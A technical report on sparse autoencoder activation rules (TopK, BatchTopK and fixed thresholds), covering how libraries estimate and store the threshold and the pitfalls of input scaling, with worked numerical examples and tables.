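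*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK using Lagrange multipliers. A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit on the number of active latents into a penalty λ for each active latent. In the idealized case, activating a latent is worthwhile when its squared activation, z², is greater than λ. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, BatchTopK has one for each batch, and a fixed threshold corresponds to one for all text.

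Real dictionary directions overlap, so z² is only a rough guide to what a latent contributes. Ranking raw scores is also appropriate only if the directions have equal lengths. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) corrects for unequal lengths in crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the activations of two models from one set of latents. Each latent therefore has two decoder directions, and the BatchTopK version multiplies each latent's score by the sum of its two directions' lengths before ranking.

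### One token in two batches

Suppose k = 2, the SAE has four latents, and three tokens have these scores, sorted from high to low:

| Token | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 1 |
| B | 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| C | 6, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 |

A batch of two tokens keeps its four highest scores. If token A is batched with B, those scores are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and A keeps three latents. If A is batched with C, they are 6, 5.5, 5 and 4.5, and A keeps one. A's scores are the same in both batches, but an analyst would list three features for it in one run and one in the other.

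In training this does little damage, because large batches of shuffled tokens all have similar cut-offs. For example, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) drew training batches of 4,096 tokens from a shuffled buffer of about 500,000. Analysis batches are usually much less mixed. A researcher may run one document, or a hundred prompts from the same template, and the tokens in such a batch resemble one another.

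The batch rule forces the average L0 to k on any text with enough positive scores. In a batch of tokens like C, it keeps two latents per token and drops scores of 4.5 and 3.5. In a batch of tokens like B, it also keeps two per token, including scores of 0.5. Someone comparing the two kinds of text would find an L0 of 2 in both and miss that the scores are far stronger in the first.

Batch ranking can also distort counts of how often latents fire together. Take two unrelated latents that each score 3 on a random half of all tokens and 0 on the rest. Let half the batches have a cut-off of 2 and half a cut-off of 4.5. In the low-cut-off batches, each latent fires on half the tokens and both fire on a quarter. In the other batches neither fires at all. Over all tokens, each latent fires on 1/4 and both fire on 1/8, although independent latents would coincide on only 1/16. The phi coefficient,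 a correlation measure for yes-or-no variables, is

φ = (1/8 − 1/16) / (1/4 × 3/4) = 1/3

The whole correlation comes from the moving cut-off. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) avoided this correlation by using 5 million tokens to set a fixed threshold for each latent, which made every firing decision independent of the batch. He had trained BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 large and was measuring co-occurrence over 35 million tokens. The average |φ| between latents was about 0.0023, and he wanted to detect a 7.5% reduction in it, so even a slight artefact could have hidden the result.

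Batch size can also matter when BatchTopK is used outside SAEs. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and BatchTopK can choose which ones. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) reports that accuracy under this rule was highest when the evaluation batch was the same size as the training batch, 16 per device, and fell as the evaluation batch grew. An SAE may behave differently, since expert routing changes the model's own computation, but batch size is still an experimental variable whenever the selection rule depends on the batch.

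### The threshold formula

Bussmann and colleagues define the analysis threshold as

θ = E_X [ min { z_ij(X) : z_ij(X) > 0 } ]

where X is a batch and z_ij(X) is the value of latent j on token i after BatchTopK has set the low scores to zero. In words, take the smallest positive value that survives in each batch and average it over many batches. The SAE then runs with JumpReLU, using this one θ for every latent.

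In the example, the smallest surviving value is 2 when A is batched with B and 4.5 when A is batched with C, so θ is their average, 3.25. Under this threshold, A keeps two latents in either batch, B keeps none and C keeps all four. The table compares the three rules over both batches. Its last column gives the sum of the squared kept scores, which in the idealized case equals the total reduction in squared error.

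| Rule | A, batched with B | B | A, batched with C | C | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK for each token | 5, 4 | 2, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 6, 5.5 | 152.5 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 5 | 6, 5.5, 4.5 | 165.5 |
| Threshold of 3.25 | 5, 4 | none | 5, 4 | 6, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 180.75 |

Every rule keeps eight latents in total. BatchTopK improves on TopK because it can keep more latents for A and fewer for B. The threshold improves on BatchTopK because it can also keep more latents in one batch than in another, and the batch containing C has more high scores. For any set of scores, a single threshold applied to all tokens keeps the highest scores overall, so in the idealized case no other selection of the same number of latents removes more error.

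In this example, TopK and the threshold select the same latents for A but different ones for the other two tokens. For B, TopK keeps two latents, with scores of 2 and 0.5, while the threshold keeps none, so B's reconstruction is just the decoder bias. Keeping none is right if the low scores are noise, but if B has a real but faint feature, the threshold removes it.

Studies differ in the data and method they use to find θ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) estimates it on the training data, while Elimadi averages the minima over held-out evaluation batches. Some code keeps a moving average during training. The crosscoder study sets θ directly so that the average number of active latents (L0) on training data is k.

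### Why θ approaches a quantile

The thresholded SAE should have about k active latents per token because the batch cut-off estimates a quantile. This isn't obvious from the formula, which averages minima and doesn't include L0.

Let N_i(t) be the number of latents on token i that score above t. BatchTopK keeps nk scores, so if c lies just below the smallest of them,

(1/n) Σ N_i(c) = k

The left side is an average over the tokens in the batch. For tokens drawn independently from the same distribution, the law of large numbers brings this average close to the expected count g(t) = E[N(t)] as n grows. Since g falls as t rises, the batch cut-off must approach the value q at which g(q) = k. (This assumes that g doesn't go flat around q and that the batch has at least nk positive scores.) Each token has m scores, one per latent, so the share of all pooled scores above q is

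g(q) / m = k / m

which makes q the 1 − k/m quantile of the pooled scores. The threshold θ is an average of cut-offs that all approach q, so it approaches q too.

With 12,288 latents and k = 32, for instance, 0.26% of scores exceed q, so q is the 99.74th percentile. In the worked example, m = 4 and k = 2, so q should be the median of the twelve scores. The middle two are 3 and 3.5, and their midpoint, 3.25, equals θ. With so few tokens, the exact match is luck, but a single batch containing A, B and C keeps the same six latents as the threshold does.

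One can also skip the averaging and compute the quantile from all the data. The model card for *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, an SAE for a model of brain scans, gives a threshold computed over the SAE's whole training set of 499,000 tokens. With 4,096 latents and k = 32, the threshold is the 99.2nd percentile. According to the card, re-encoding data in new batches will not reproduce the activations from training, so users should apply the stored value.

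The larger a batch is, the closer its cut-off tends to be to q. If the number of latents above q has a standard deviation of 20 between tokens, its average over n independent tokens has a standard deviation of 20/√n. This is about 0.3 latents per token for a batch of 4,096, the size that Bussmann and colleagues used, and 5 for a batch of 16. BatchTopK corrects for this variation by moving the cut-off, so the cut-off hardly moves in training but can move a lot in a small analysis batch. Training with BatchTopK on large, mixed batches is therefore already close to training with a fixed threshold, which is the main reason to expect the later switch to a fixed threshold to have a mild effect.

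The equation g(q) = k holds for the distribution of tokens used to set θ. On other text, the average L0 is the expected number of scores above θ, which may differ from k. In the example, a document full of tokens like C would have an L0 of 4, and one full of tokens like B would have an L0 of 0. This variation helps researchers see whether some texts activate more latents than others, but it complicates comparisons of reconstruction error, as in Llama Scope's test on long texts.

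Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that among their BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, those with a higher L0 had a lower threshold. This fits the quantile account, since a larger k means a lower quantile, but each SAE has its own weights and its scores may differ for other reasons too.

### Is the thresholded form equivalent?

Ranking a batch and applying a fixed threshold are not exactly equivalent, as the earlier four-latent example showed, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* asserts that they are. The derivation supports a weaker claim. As batches of independent, training-like tokens grow, the two rules disagree only about scores very close to the cut-off. They are not equivalent for batches of ordinary size or for text unlike the training data.

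The L0 values in the same study show the difference. The study compares four families of SAE, all with 16,384 latents and a BatchTopK budget of k = 20. Matryoshka SAEs nest a small dictionary inside a larger one. Temporal SAEs reserve some latents for information that changes slowly across a text. Persistent SAEs, the study's own design, let each latent's value carry over from earlier tokens at a learned rate. Exact batch selection would give each family an average L0 of 20.

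| SAE family | L0 on Pythia-160M | L0 on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| Matryoshka | 19.3 | 19.9 |
| Temporal | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Persistent | 22.3 | 22.6 |

The averages range from 5% below the budget to 13% above it. Differences this large rarely matter when describing an SAE in general terms, but they matter when comparing designs that are supposed to be equally sparse. On Pythia-160M, the Persistent SAE had 17% more newly active latents per token than the plain BatchTopK SAE.

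Averaging the cut-offs of poorly mixed batches may explain part of the excess. Suppose k = 20 and half the batches come from sparse texts, where the number of latents per token scoring above t is 20 × 2^(4−t), and half from dense texts, where it is 20 × 2^(6−t). The batch cut-offs are then 4 and 6, which gives θ = 5. At that threshold, sparse texts have 10 active latents per token and dense texts have 40, for an average of 25. The quantile of the pooled scores, about 5.3, would give the intended 20. The average of the cut-offs is too low here because lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 adds 20 latents per token on dense text, while raising it from 4 to 5 removes only 10 on sparse text.

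The training set-ups fit this explanation. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on shuffled single tokens, and the Temporal SAEs on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The Persistent SAEs needed unbroken sequences of 256 tokens, so a training step of about 2,048 tokens covered only eight passages. Only the Persistent SAEs ended up above 20. This isn't a clean test, because their decoder also works differently. Poor mixing also doesn't explain why the other families ended up slightly below 20. Their evaluation text may have had somewhat lower scores than the text used to set θ.

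The two rules can also keep the same number of latents on average and still differ on individual tokens. In the worked example, both keep eight latents over the two batches but differ on every token, so a claim that a certain latent fired on a certain word depends on the rule.

### The 2024 experiments

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens of web text, cut into sequences of at most 128 tokens, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. The GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionary had 16,384.

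At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and a smaller increase in downstream loss than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. It also did better than TopK across the values of k on GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma-2-2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but a smaller increase in downstream loss only at k = 16. JumpReLU training can't fix L0 in advance, so the L0 of the two kinds of SAE could be matched only approximately.

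The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80, with a separate peak at the low end from the marker that opens each sequence, which makes up about 1 in 128 tokens. Bussmann and colleagues cite this peak as an example of why a fixed count is wasteful, but the opening markers probably account for little of the gain. With k = 32, using one latent instead of 32 on each marker frees 31 for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a latent each. Most of the benefit must come from variation among ordinary tokens.

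The method's developers also compared the two ways of running a trained BatchTopK SAE in an early sweep on GPT-2 small. The fixed threshold did slightly better than the batch ranking. They attributed this to the batch cut-off being a noisier version of the same threshold, which agrees with the table of squared scores above. They cautioned that the result came from a single sweep and might not generalize.

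### Reconstruction error under both rules

Elimadi repeats the comparison and reports numbers for six SAEs, three trained on each of two versions of GPT-2 small. Both versions continued training from the same checkpoint on the same billion tokens, one in the standard way and one with adversarial perturbations to its inputs, which made it more robust. The three SAEs for each version differed only in random seed. Each SAE had 12,288 latents and k = 32, and was trained on 300 million tokens.

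| Model and seed | Error with batch ranking | Error with threshold | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 42 | 1.1624 | 1.1546 | 0.785 |
| Standard, 43 | 1.1579 | 1.1511 | 0.783 |
| Standard, 44 | 1.1601 | 1.1526 | 0.787 |
| Robust, 42 | 1.1301 | 1.1262 | 0.741 |
| Robust, 43 | 1.1295 | 1.1265 | 0.742 |
| Robust, 44 | 1.1284 | 1.1254 | 0.743 |

The threshold gave the lower error in all six cases, by 0.6% to 0.7% on the standard model and about 0.3% on the robust one. The consistency matters more than the size because it rules out one lucky seed as the cause. The thresholds varied by only 0.004 between seeds on the standard model and 0.002 on the robust one. They differed between the two models, so a threshold from one SAE shouldn't be reused on another, even when both share a design and a value of k.

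Elimadi estimated θ on held-out evaluation batches, so the threshold suited the kind of text it was tested on, and the comparison doesn't measure what happens when the text changes. Elimadi also gives the error figures without the average L0 under the threshold. As the example with sparse and dense texts showed, an average of batch cut-offs can let in somewhat more than k latents, and a few extra latents could produce part of a gain below 1%.

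Elimadi uses the lower error on the robust model as evidence that its activations are easier to break into sparse parts. Averaged over seeds, the robust model's error was lower by 0.0308 with batch ranking and by 0.0267 with the threshold, the rule an analyst would normally use. Switching to the threshold therefore shrank the gap by about an eighth.

### Swapping rules between trained SAEs

In the same early sweep, the developers applied BatchTopK to an SAE trained with TopK, and TopK to one trained with BatchTopK. Both combinations performed poorly. If BatchTopK merely selected better latents, it should have helped the TopK-trained SAE too. The developers concluded that the training rule shapes the weights, so the advantage of BatchTopK doesn't come only from how it selects latents after training.

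The penalty was much smaller in later measurements on Gemma-2-2B. In the test by Balagansky and colleagues described earlier, the TopK-trained SAE lost only 0.0066 of its explained variance under a threshold. A BatchTopK-trained SAE did better with the threshold than with TopK, but only by 0.0013. As in the 2024 test, each SAE did better with the rule closer to its own training, but here the differences were small.

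The two results are hard to reconcile fully. They come from different language models and dictionary sizes, and Balagansky and colleagues used a threshold, while the earlier test used batch ranking. A threshold and a large mixed batch should give similar results, so the difference in method probably isn't the whole explanation. The later figures are the better guide to the size of the effect on Gemma-2-2B, but they don't show that swaps are safe in general.

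*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tests a related change by limiting the decoder of thresholded BatchTopK SAEs, trained at k = 20, to at most the 20 highest latents on each token. Explained variance fell from 0.931 to 0.929 on Pythia-160M and from 0.729 to 0.717 on Gemma-2-2B. With a limit of 40, explained variance was the same as with no limit on both models. So the latents ranked 21st to 40th carry information on some tokens, especially in Gemma, and those ranked below 40th add almost nothing. The limit changes less than a full switch to TopK would, because it leaves tokens with fewer than 20 active latents as they are.

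BatchTopK training also makes an SAE more tolerant of a higher L0. Balagansky and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs kept improving in reconstruction as L0 rose from 128 to 512, unlike the TopK SAEs that Gao and colleagues tested. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to the mix of active-latent counts within each batch. Lowering L0 works less well. As they reduced k, a BatchTopK SAE trained at k = 128 gained almost-dead latents faster than the SAE they had trained at many values of k. Lowering θ raises L0, so an analyst has more room to lower θ than to raise it.

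### One cut-off for every latent

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies latents that are active on a text but inactive on a paraphrase of it. Under TopK or batch ranking, this can happen because other latents score higher, but under a fixed threshold the latent's own score must have fallen to θ or below. The drop may be small, so a researcher who finds such a case should check the pre-activation before concluding that the SAE represents the two texts differently.

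Like BatchTopK, the fixed threshold compares all latents on a single scale. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls the batch ranking an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but extreme scores displace latents that fire often with moderate scores. It proposes Sampled-SAE, which restricts the ranking to a pool of candidate latents chosen beforehand. Replacing the ranking with θ after training doesn't remove the bias. With θ = 3.25, a latent that scores 3 on every relevant token never fires, while one that scores 9 on one token in a thousand fires on each of those tokens. If the decoder directions have length 1, a latent's value is also the size of its contribution to the reconstruction, so a feature that always makes a small contribution tends to stay below a shared threshold.

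Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a similar problem in terms of L0. A BatchTopK SAE uses one cut-off, θ, for the whole dictionary. That cut-off can be too low for some latents and too high for others, and no single value corrects both. Training can't adjust θ directly because BatchTopK provides no gradient for it. They suggest that JumpReLU SAEs work better at a high L0 because each latent can learn its own threshold.

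## How software libraries estimate and save the threshold

During BatchTopK training, the software ranks the scores in each batch and trains on the ones it keeps, without using θ. It estimates θ separately for later use, so a bad estimate doesn't affect the weights or the training loss and only causes problems when someone loads the finished SAE. Three open-source Python libraries, dictionary_learning, Overcomplete and SAELens, each handle θ differently.

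### What each library does

Marks, Karvonen and Mueller developed the dictionary_learning library. Pach, Karthik and colleagues published a copy of it with their code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), and the details below come from that copy. θ starts at −1 and stays there for the first 1,000 training steps. The next batch sets θ to its smallest surviving positive score, and each later batch moves θ 0.1% of the way towards that batch's smallest such score. The library saves θ and k in the same file as the weights. Its loading function, from_pretrained, restores all of them and stops with an error if the user asks for a different k. This function is still in use, and the model card of *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, a BatchTopK SAE from July 2026 for the open model Qwen3-8B, includes instructions for loading the SAE with it.

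In dictionary_learning, an argument to the encoding function determines whether it applies the threshold or batch ranking. The threshold is the default, and only the training loss uses batch ranking. An analyst who loads an SAE and encodes text therefore gets the threshold without setting the argument.

Overcomplete relies on the training and evaluation modes built into PyTorch, the framework beneath all three libraries. Calling eval() puts a model in evaluation mode. According to the Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE*, the library's documentation page, Overcomplete then ignores k and applies a stored running threshold. The page also warns that the top_k setting counts scores for the entire batch. To keep an average of 32 latents per token in batches of 4,096 tokens, a user has to enter 131,072, because entering 32 would keep fewer than one latent per hundred tokens.

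SAELens converts BatchTopK SAEs, including Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, to JumpReLU SAEs when it saves them. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide from the library's maintainers at Decode Research, explains that this lets them work consistently on batches of any size. The loaded SAE is an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, so users can't run the ranking step by accident. The guide doesn't explain how SAELens estimates θ.

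Researchers can also write the rule themselves in a few lines. Stevens's guide *Training SAEs*, last updated in November 2025, gives an example that starts θ at 0, updates it from the first batch onward, and uses PyTorch's training and evaluation modes to switch between training and analysis behavior.

| | Starting θ | First update | Weight of each new minimum | What switches to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
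| dictionary_learning | −1 | after step 1,000 | 0.001 | nothing, it is the default |
| Overcomplete | – | – | 0.1, if its momentum of 0.9 applies to the old value | eval() |
| SAELens | – | – | – | saving for inference |
| Stevens's code | 0 | first batch | the user's choice | eval() |

(A dash means that the documentation doesn't specify the setting.)

Some releases store θ separately from the weights. The file for the *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations* has one entry for the weights and separate entries for θ and for the mean and scale of the input. Code that reads only the weights will not load θ, and this may not produce an error message. PyTorch 2.6 and later give an error when opening this file with default settings because of the format of the stored mean, and the model card explains a workaround.

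### How the moving average works

Bussmann and colleagues define θ as an average of batch minima. Instead of storing all the minima, software can update a running value after each batch:

θ ← (1 − β)θ + βm

Here m is the smallest positive score surviving in the current batch, and β is its weight. If θ starts at 2.0 and m is 3.0 in every later batch, then with β = 0.1, θ rises to 2.1, 2.19 and 2.27 over the first three batches and reaches 2.65 after ten. With β = 0.001, θ is only 2.01 after ten batches and takes 1,000 to reach 2.63.

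After repeated updates, a batch from j steps ago has a weight of β(1 − β)^j in θ, so the last n batches together have a weight of 1 − (1 − β)^n. With β = 0.1, the last 10 batches account for 65% of the weight in θ and the last 44 for 99%. With β = 0.001, the last 1,000 batches account for 63% and the last 4,600 or so for 99%. In general, θ mostly reflects roughly the last 1/β batches.

A short memory follows the SAE's weights closely as they change, but it makes θ noisier. If the minima vary independently from batch to batch with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of θ is

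s √(β / (2 − β))

which is 23% of s for β = 0.1 and 2% for β = 0.001. With the larger β, the final θ depends noticeably on which batches happened to come last.

The names of these settings are easy to misread. In dictionary_learning, threshold_beta is 0.999 and is the weight of the old value, so it equals 1 − β in the formula above. In Stevens's code, momentum is the weight of the new minimum. Copying 0.999 from the first into the second would set θ almost entirely from the last batch's minimum. The Overcomplete page gives a default momentum of 0.9 without a formula. If 0.9 is the weight of the old value, as in most optimizers, then β = 0.1.

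### Training that ends before θ settles

Suppose an SAE with k = 32 has a true cut-off of 2.0, and the number of latents above the threshold doubles each time the threshold drops by 0.5. If θ starts at 0, as in Stevens's code, and every batch has a minimum of 2.0, then after t batches θ is 2(1 − (1 − β)^t).

| Batches | θ with β = 0.1 | L0 | θ with β = 0.001 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 84 | 0.02 | 498 |
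| 100 | 2.00 | 32 | 0.19 | 393 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 1.26 | 89 |
| 5,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 1.99 | 33 |

With the slow average, an SAE trained for 1,000 batches has nearly three times as many active latents in analysis as in training. The training loss does not reflect this difference because training uses the ranking.

The dictionary_learning code avoids the pull towards 0 by setting θ to the first minimum it sees. In a short run, however, that one batch keeps most of the weight. The library's own end-to-end test trains on 10 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 1,220 steps. A BatchTopK SAE on that schedule would update θ only about 220 times, and the first minimum would still make up 80% of it. (The test itself covers only TopK and ReLU SAEs, so it wouldn't catch a fault in θ.)

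Annealing L0 causes a similar lag. Some training runs start with a high k and lower it gradually, which raises the batch minimum. In the example, lowering k from 128 to 32 raises the minimum from 1.0 to 2.0. If the minimum rises steadily over 1,000 batches, an average with β = 0.1 ends at 1.99. An average with β = 0.001 ends at 1.37, which gives an L0 of 77. After another 1,000 batches at k = 32, it reaches 1.77, and L0 is still 44. A schedule like Llama Scope's finishes lowering k early in training, so even a slow average can approach the new minimum if the run is long enough.

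A smaller final batch can distort a fast average. Overcomplete's top_k is a fixed count, so the smaller batch keeps more latents per token. With top_k at 131,072, a final batch of 1,024 tokens keeps 128 latents per token instead of 32, and in the example its smallest kept activation is 1.0. With β = 0.1, this batch lowers θ from 2.0 to 1.9 and raises L0 to about 37. Dropping incomplete batches during training prevents this.

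### Mistakes in loading and encoding

PyTorch models start in training mode, and loading weights doesn't change the mode. If an analyst forgets to call eval() on Stevens's code, it uses batch ranking, so the results for one text depend on the others in the batch, which θ was meant to prevent. In training mode the code also keeps updating θ. With a momentum of 0.1, 88% of θ comes from the new text after 20 batches of unusual text, and calling eval() afterwards doesn't restore the original value. Neither dictionary_learning nor a converted SAE from SAELens has this problem, because the rule they use doesn't depend on PyTorch's mode.

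A θ still at its starting value turns the SAE into a plain ReLU SAE. Stevens's code does this on purpose whenever θ is 0 or less, and a comment gives an untrained SAE as an example. In dictionary_learning, it happens because θ starts at −1 and the scores pass through ReLU before being compared with it, so every positive score is kept. This affects checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps. A researcher who tracks how latents develop during training could see L0 fall sharply just after step 1,000 only because θ has received a value. They couldn't detect this from the training log, because the trainer records k as the "effective" L0 and never measures L0 under the threshold.

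The shape of the input also affects the ranking step. Language-model activations often come as a three-dimensional block of texts, tokens and vector entries, but the dictionary_learning code uses the first dimension as the number of tokens when ranking. Given 8 texts of 128 tokens and k = 32, it keeps 8 × 32 = 256 scores for 1,024 tokens, an L0 of 0.25. The threshold isn't affected because it is applied to each score separately. Decode Research records that SAELens version 6.16.2, of 18 October 2025, "improved" its BatchTopK handling of inputs with three or more dimensions, but doesn't describe the earlier behaviour.

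### Decoder directions of unequal length

Users sometimes rescale an SAE's decoder directions to length 1 so that the latents' values are comparable, but this can change which latents TopK keeps. For example, if latent A has a score of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, and latent B has a score of 2 and a direction of length 1, A would contribute 1.5 to the reconstruction and B would contribute 2. TopK with k = 1 keeps A because its score is higher. Doubling A's direction and halving its encoder weights and bias to compensate lowers A's score to 1.5, so TopK keeps B instead.

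Rescaling can also change which latents are active when they share a threshold. With θ = 1.8, both latents are active before the rescaling, but only B is active afterwards. Keeping the original behaviour requires lowering A's threshold to 0.9, so the SAE needs a separate threshold for each latent. With ReLU, the rescaling doesn't change which latents are active because the cut-off is 0.

Both dictionary_learning and Stevens's guide avoid the problem by resetting every direction to length 1 after each training step. The encoder then learns with those lengths already in place, and there is nothing to rescale later. OpenMOSS, a research group with its own SAE library, uses another method. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models* describes an option, on by default, that multiplies each pre-activation by the length of its direction before the activation rule and divides it again afterwards. In this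 report's notation, OpenMOSS gives the result as

f_i = z_i · g(z_i ‖d_i‖)

where d_i is the latent's direction and g decides whether to keep it. The decision now rests on z_i‖d_i‖, the size of the latent's contribution, which stays the same when someone rescales the direction and compensates in the encoder. OpenMOSS introduced the option for a different reason, to stop training from lengthening the directions in order to shrink the latents' values and so lower the sparsity penalty.

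In version 6.14.0, released on 10 October 2025, SAELens made a change that Decode Research's *Releases* (2025) describes as rescaling the TopK SAE decoder during training. The change also included updates to the BatchTopK documentation and tests. SAEs from earlier versions may have decoder directions of unequal length, so anyone who normalizes them should check that the same latents stay active. SAELens doesn't allow decoder lengths to be folded into the other weights for Temporal SAEs, which it added in version 6.20.0 on 27 October 2025.

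### Fixes in the SAELens changelog

Two other entries could affect a comparison between SAEs. Version 6.12.3, of 26 September 2025, fixed how old SAELens TopK SAEs are converted on loading. Results from such an SAE under an earlier version are worth repeating, and the saved file may be fine because the fault was in the conversion. Version 6.16.3, of 18 October 2025, changed the Matryoshka code to match dictionary_learning. Decode Research had added Matryoshka training five days earlier, in version 6.15.0, so Matryoshka SAEs trained between the two releases used different code.

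Neither entry gives the size of the effect on L0 or reconstruction error. A user with an affected SAE has to measure it, and should record the library version with the results.

### Checking a loaded SAE

The simplest check is to run the training and analysis rules on the same held-out tokens and compare L0 and reconstruction error. The sample should contain at least several thousand tokens, shuffled from many texts of the kind used in training. Inputs must be scaled as they were in training. The marker that opens each text must also be included or left out as it was in training, because its activations are unusual. SAELens 6.14.1, released on 10 October 2025, corrected example notebooks that looked for the marker setting in the wrong place.

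How to get the ranked version depends on the library:

- In dictionary_learning, arrange the activations with one row per token and call the encoding function with use_threshold=False. The library's evaluation function reports L0 and explained variance, but only under the threshold.
- In Overcomplete or Stevens's code, use training mode on a copy of the SAE, so that the original θ is safe. Overcomplete's top_k also has to match the number of tokens in the sample.
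- With a converted SAE from SAELens, compute the pre-activations and keep the n × k highest positive ones by hand. The training configuration gives k.

Ranking should give an average L0 of exactly k if enough scores are positive. With the threshold, an L0 within about 15% of k and an error within 1% of the error under ranking are no cause for concern, judging by the measurements in the previous section. If L0 is many times larger than k, θ probably never left its starting value. If the excess is smaller, the average may not have caught up. If L0 equals k exactly in every batch, the tool is probably still ranking.

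The ranked run also helps locate a fault, because it doesn't depend on θ. If its error is far above the published figure, the fault is probably in the weights or the input scaling. If only the thresholded run looks wrong, the user can replace θ with a value just below the nk-th highest score in a large sample that resembles the training data, then measure L0 again on other tokens.

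## Input scaling that differs between training and analysis

A correct threshold gives wrong results if the activations reach the SAE on a different scale from the one used in training. Most training pipelines rescale activations because their lengths differ greatly between models and layers. If an SAE trains with a squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the latents' values, doubling the length of every activation doubles the latents too. The error term then grows fourfold and the penalty only twofold, so the same λ is half as strong relative to the error. Rescaling all activations to a standard length lets researchers reuse one set of training settings, which is the reason He and colleagues give for it. Learned thresholds also depend on scale. Decode Research starts JumpReLU thresholds at 0.1 in one example configuration, and notes that the settings it takes from Anthropic assume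 normalized activations.

### One factor for all tokens, or one for each

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues multiply every activation vector by

S = √D / E‖x‖

where D is the number of entries in the vector and E‖x‖ is the average length over the data. They describe this as giving the input a length of √D, but only the average length becomes √D. A token twice as long as the average is still twice as long after scaling. The factor removes the units and keeps every difference between tokens.

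Gao and colleagues normalize each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing the result by its length. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (12, 14, 16) both become (−0.71, 0, 0.71), so the SAE receives the same input for both. Multiplying every vector by a single factor of 0.5 would keep them different, as (0.5, 1, 1.5) and (6, 7, 8).

*ScopeSAE* (2026) also normalizes each token, because it trains one TopK SAE on activations from many layers, and their scales vary substantially. It saves each token's mean and scale and uses them to undo the normalization before putting the reconstruction back into the model.

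The two treatments also weight tokens differently in training. With a single scaling factor, a 10% error on a vector of length 800 adds four times as much to the squared-error loss as a 10% error on one of length 400. With per-token normalization, both errors add the same amount.

Even when the inputs are normalized, the lengths of the encoder rows can affect an SAE. A latent with a long encoder row can outscore the others whatever the input is. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested a variant that scaled the inputs to a fixed length but let the lengths of the encoder rows vary. That SAE explained 29.7% of the variance, against 77.0% for the baseline, and 93.5% of its latents were dead. The variant used the same scaling in training and analysis, so the poor results come from its training design.

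### Folding the factor into the weights

Folding removes the need to scale inputs at analysis time. During training, the encoder computes

z = W_enc (Sx) + b_enc

and dividing both sides by S gives

z / S = W_enc x + b_enc / S

So an SAE with the same encoder weights and a bias of b_enc/S can take the unscaled x, and its scores are the original scores divided by S. ReLU and TopK keep the same latents, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the signs or order of the scores. JumpReLU keeps a latent if z > θ, which is the same as z/S > θ/S, so its threshold must become θ/S.

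The decoder learned to reconstruct Sx, so its output also has to be divided by S:

x̂ = W_dec (f / S) + b_dec / S

The latents already arrive as f/S, so the decoder weights stay as they are and only the decoder bias changes.

If D = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and the average length is 400, then S = 64/400 = 0.16. Folding changes a latent's threshold from 0.8 to 5 and its bias from −0.4 to −2.5. If the latent's dot product w · x is 20, its score is 0.16 × 20 − 0.4 = 2.8 in training and 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 after folding, which equals 2.8/0.16. Both versions of the latent turn on when w · x exceeds 7.5.

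Another way to fold is to multiply the encoder weights by S and divide the decoder weights and bias by S. The latents then keep their training values and θ stays at 0.8, but a decoder direction that had length 1 now has length 6.25. If someone later resets the directions to length 1 and compensates in the encoder, θ has to change to 5, so a published threshold is usable only with the weights it belongs to.

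He et al. list the conversions for Llama Scope's weights and biases but not for θ, which needed converting only if they set it before folding. Their release also includes transcoders, which predict the output of one of the model's sublayers from its input and have separate scaling factors for the two, S_in and S_out. In training, whether a latent stays on depends on its value times the length of its decoder direction. Folding and then resetting the directions to length 1 divides this product by S_out, so a threshold θ from training becomes θ/S_out.

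A mean subtracted from all activations can be folded into the encoder in the same way. For inputs of the form (x − μ)/s, the encoder weights become W_enc/s and the bias becomes b_enc − W_enc μ/s. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) folds in both the mean and the standard deviation, so its SAEs need no explicit normalization after training. Per-token normalization can't be folded into fixed weights because the divisor changes with every token, so an analyst has to run it each time.

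### Scaling that is missing, doubled or half converted

The example latent illustrates the effect of each mistake. The last column applies the resulting cut-off to four latents with the same bias but different dot products (60, 20, 5 and 2).

| What the analyst runs | The latent turns on when w · x exceeds | Latents on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scaling, folded or not | 7.5 | 2 |
| Folded weights with θ still 0.8 | 3.3 | 3 |
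| Unfolded weights, raw activations | 1.2 | 4 |
| Folded weights, activations scaled again | 46.9 | 1 |

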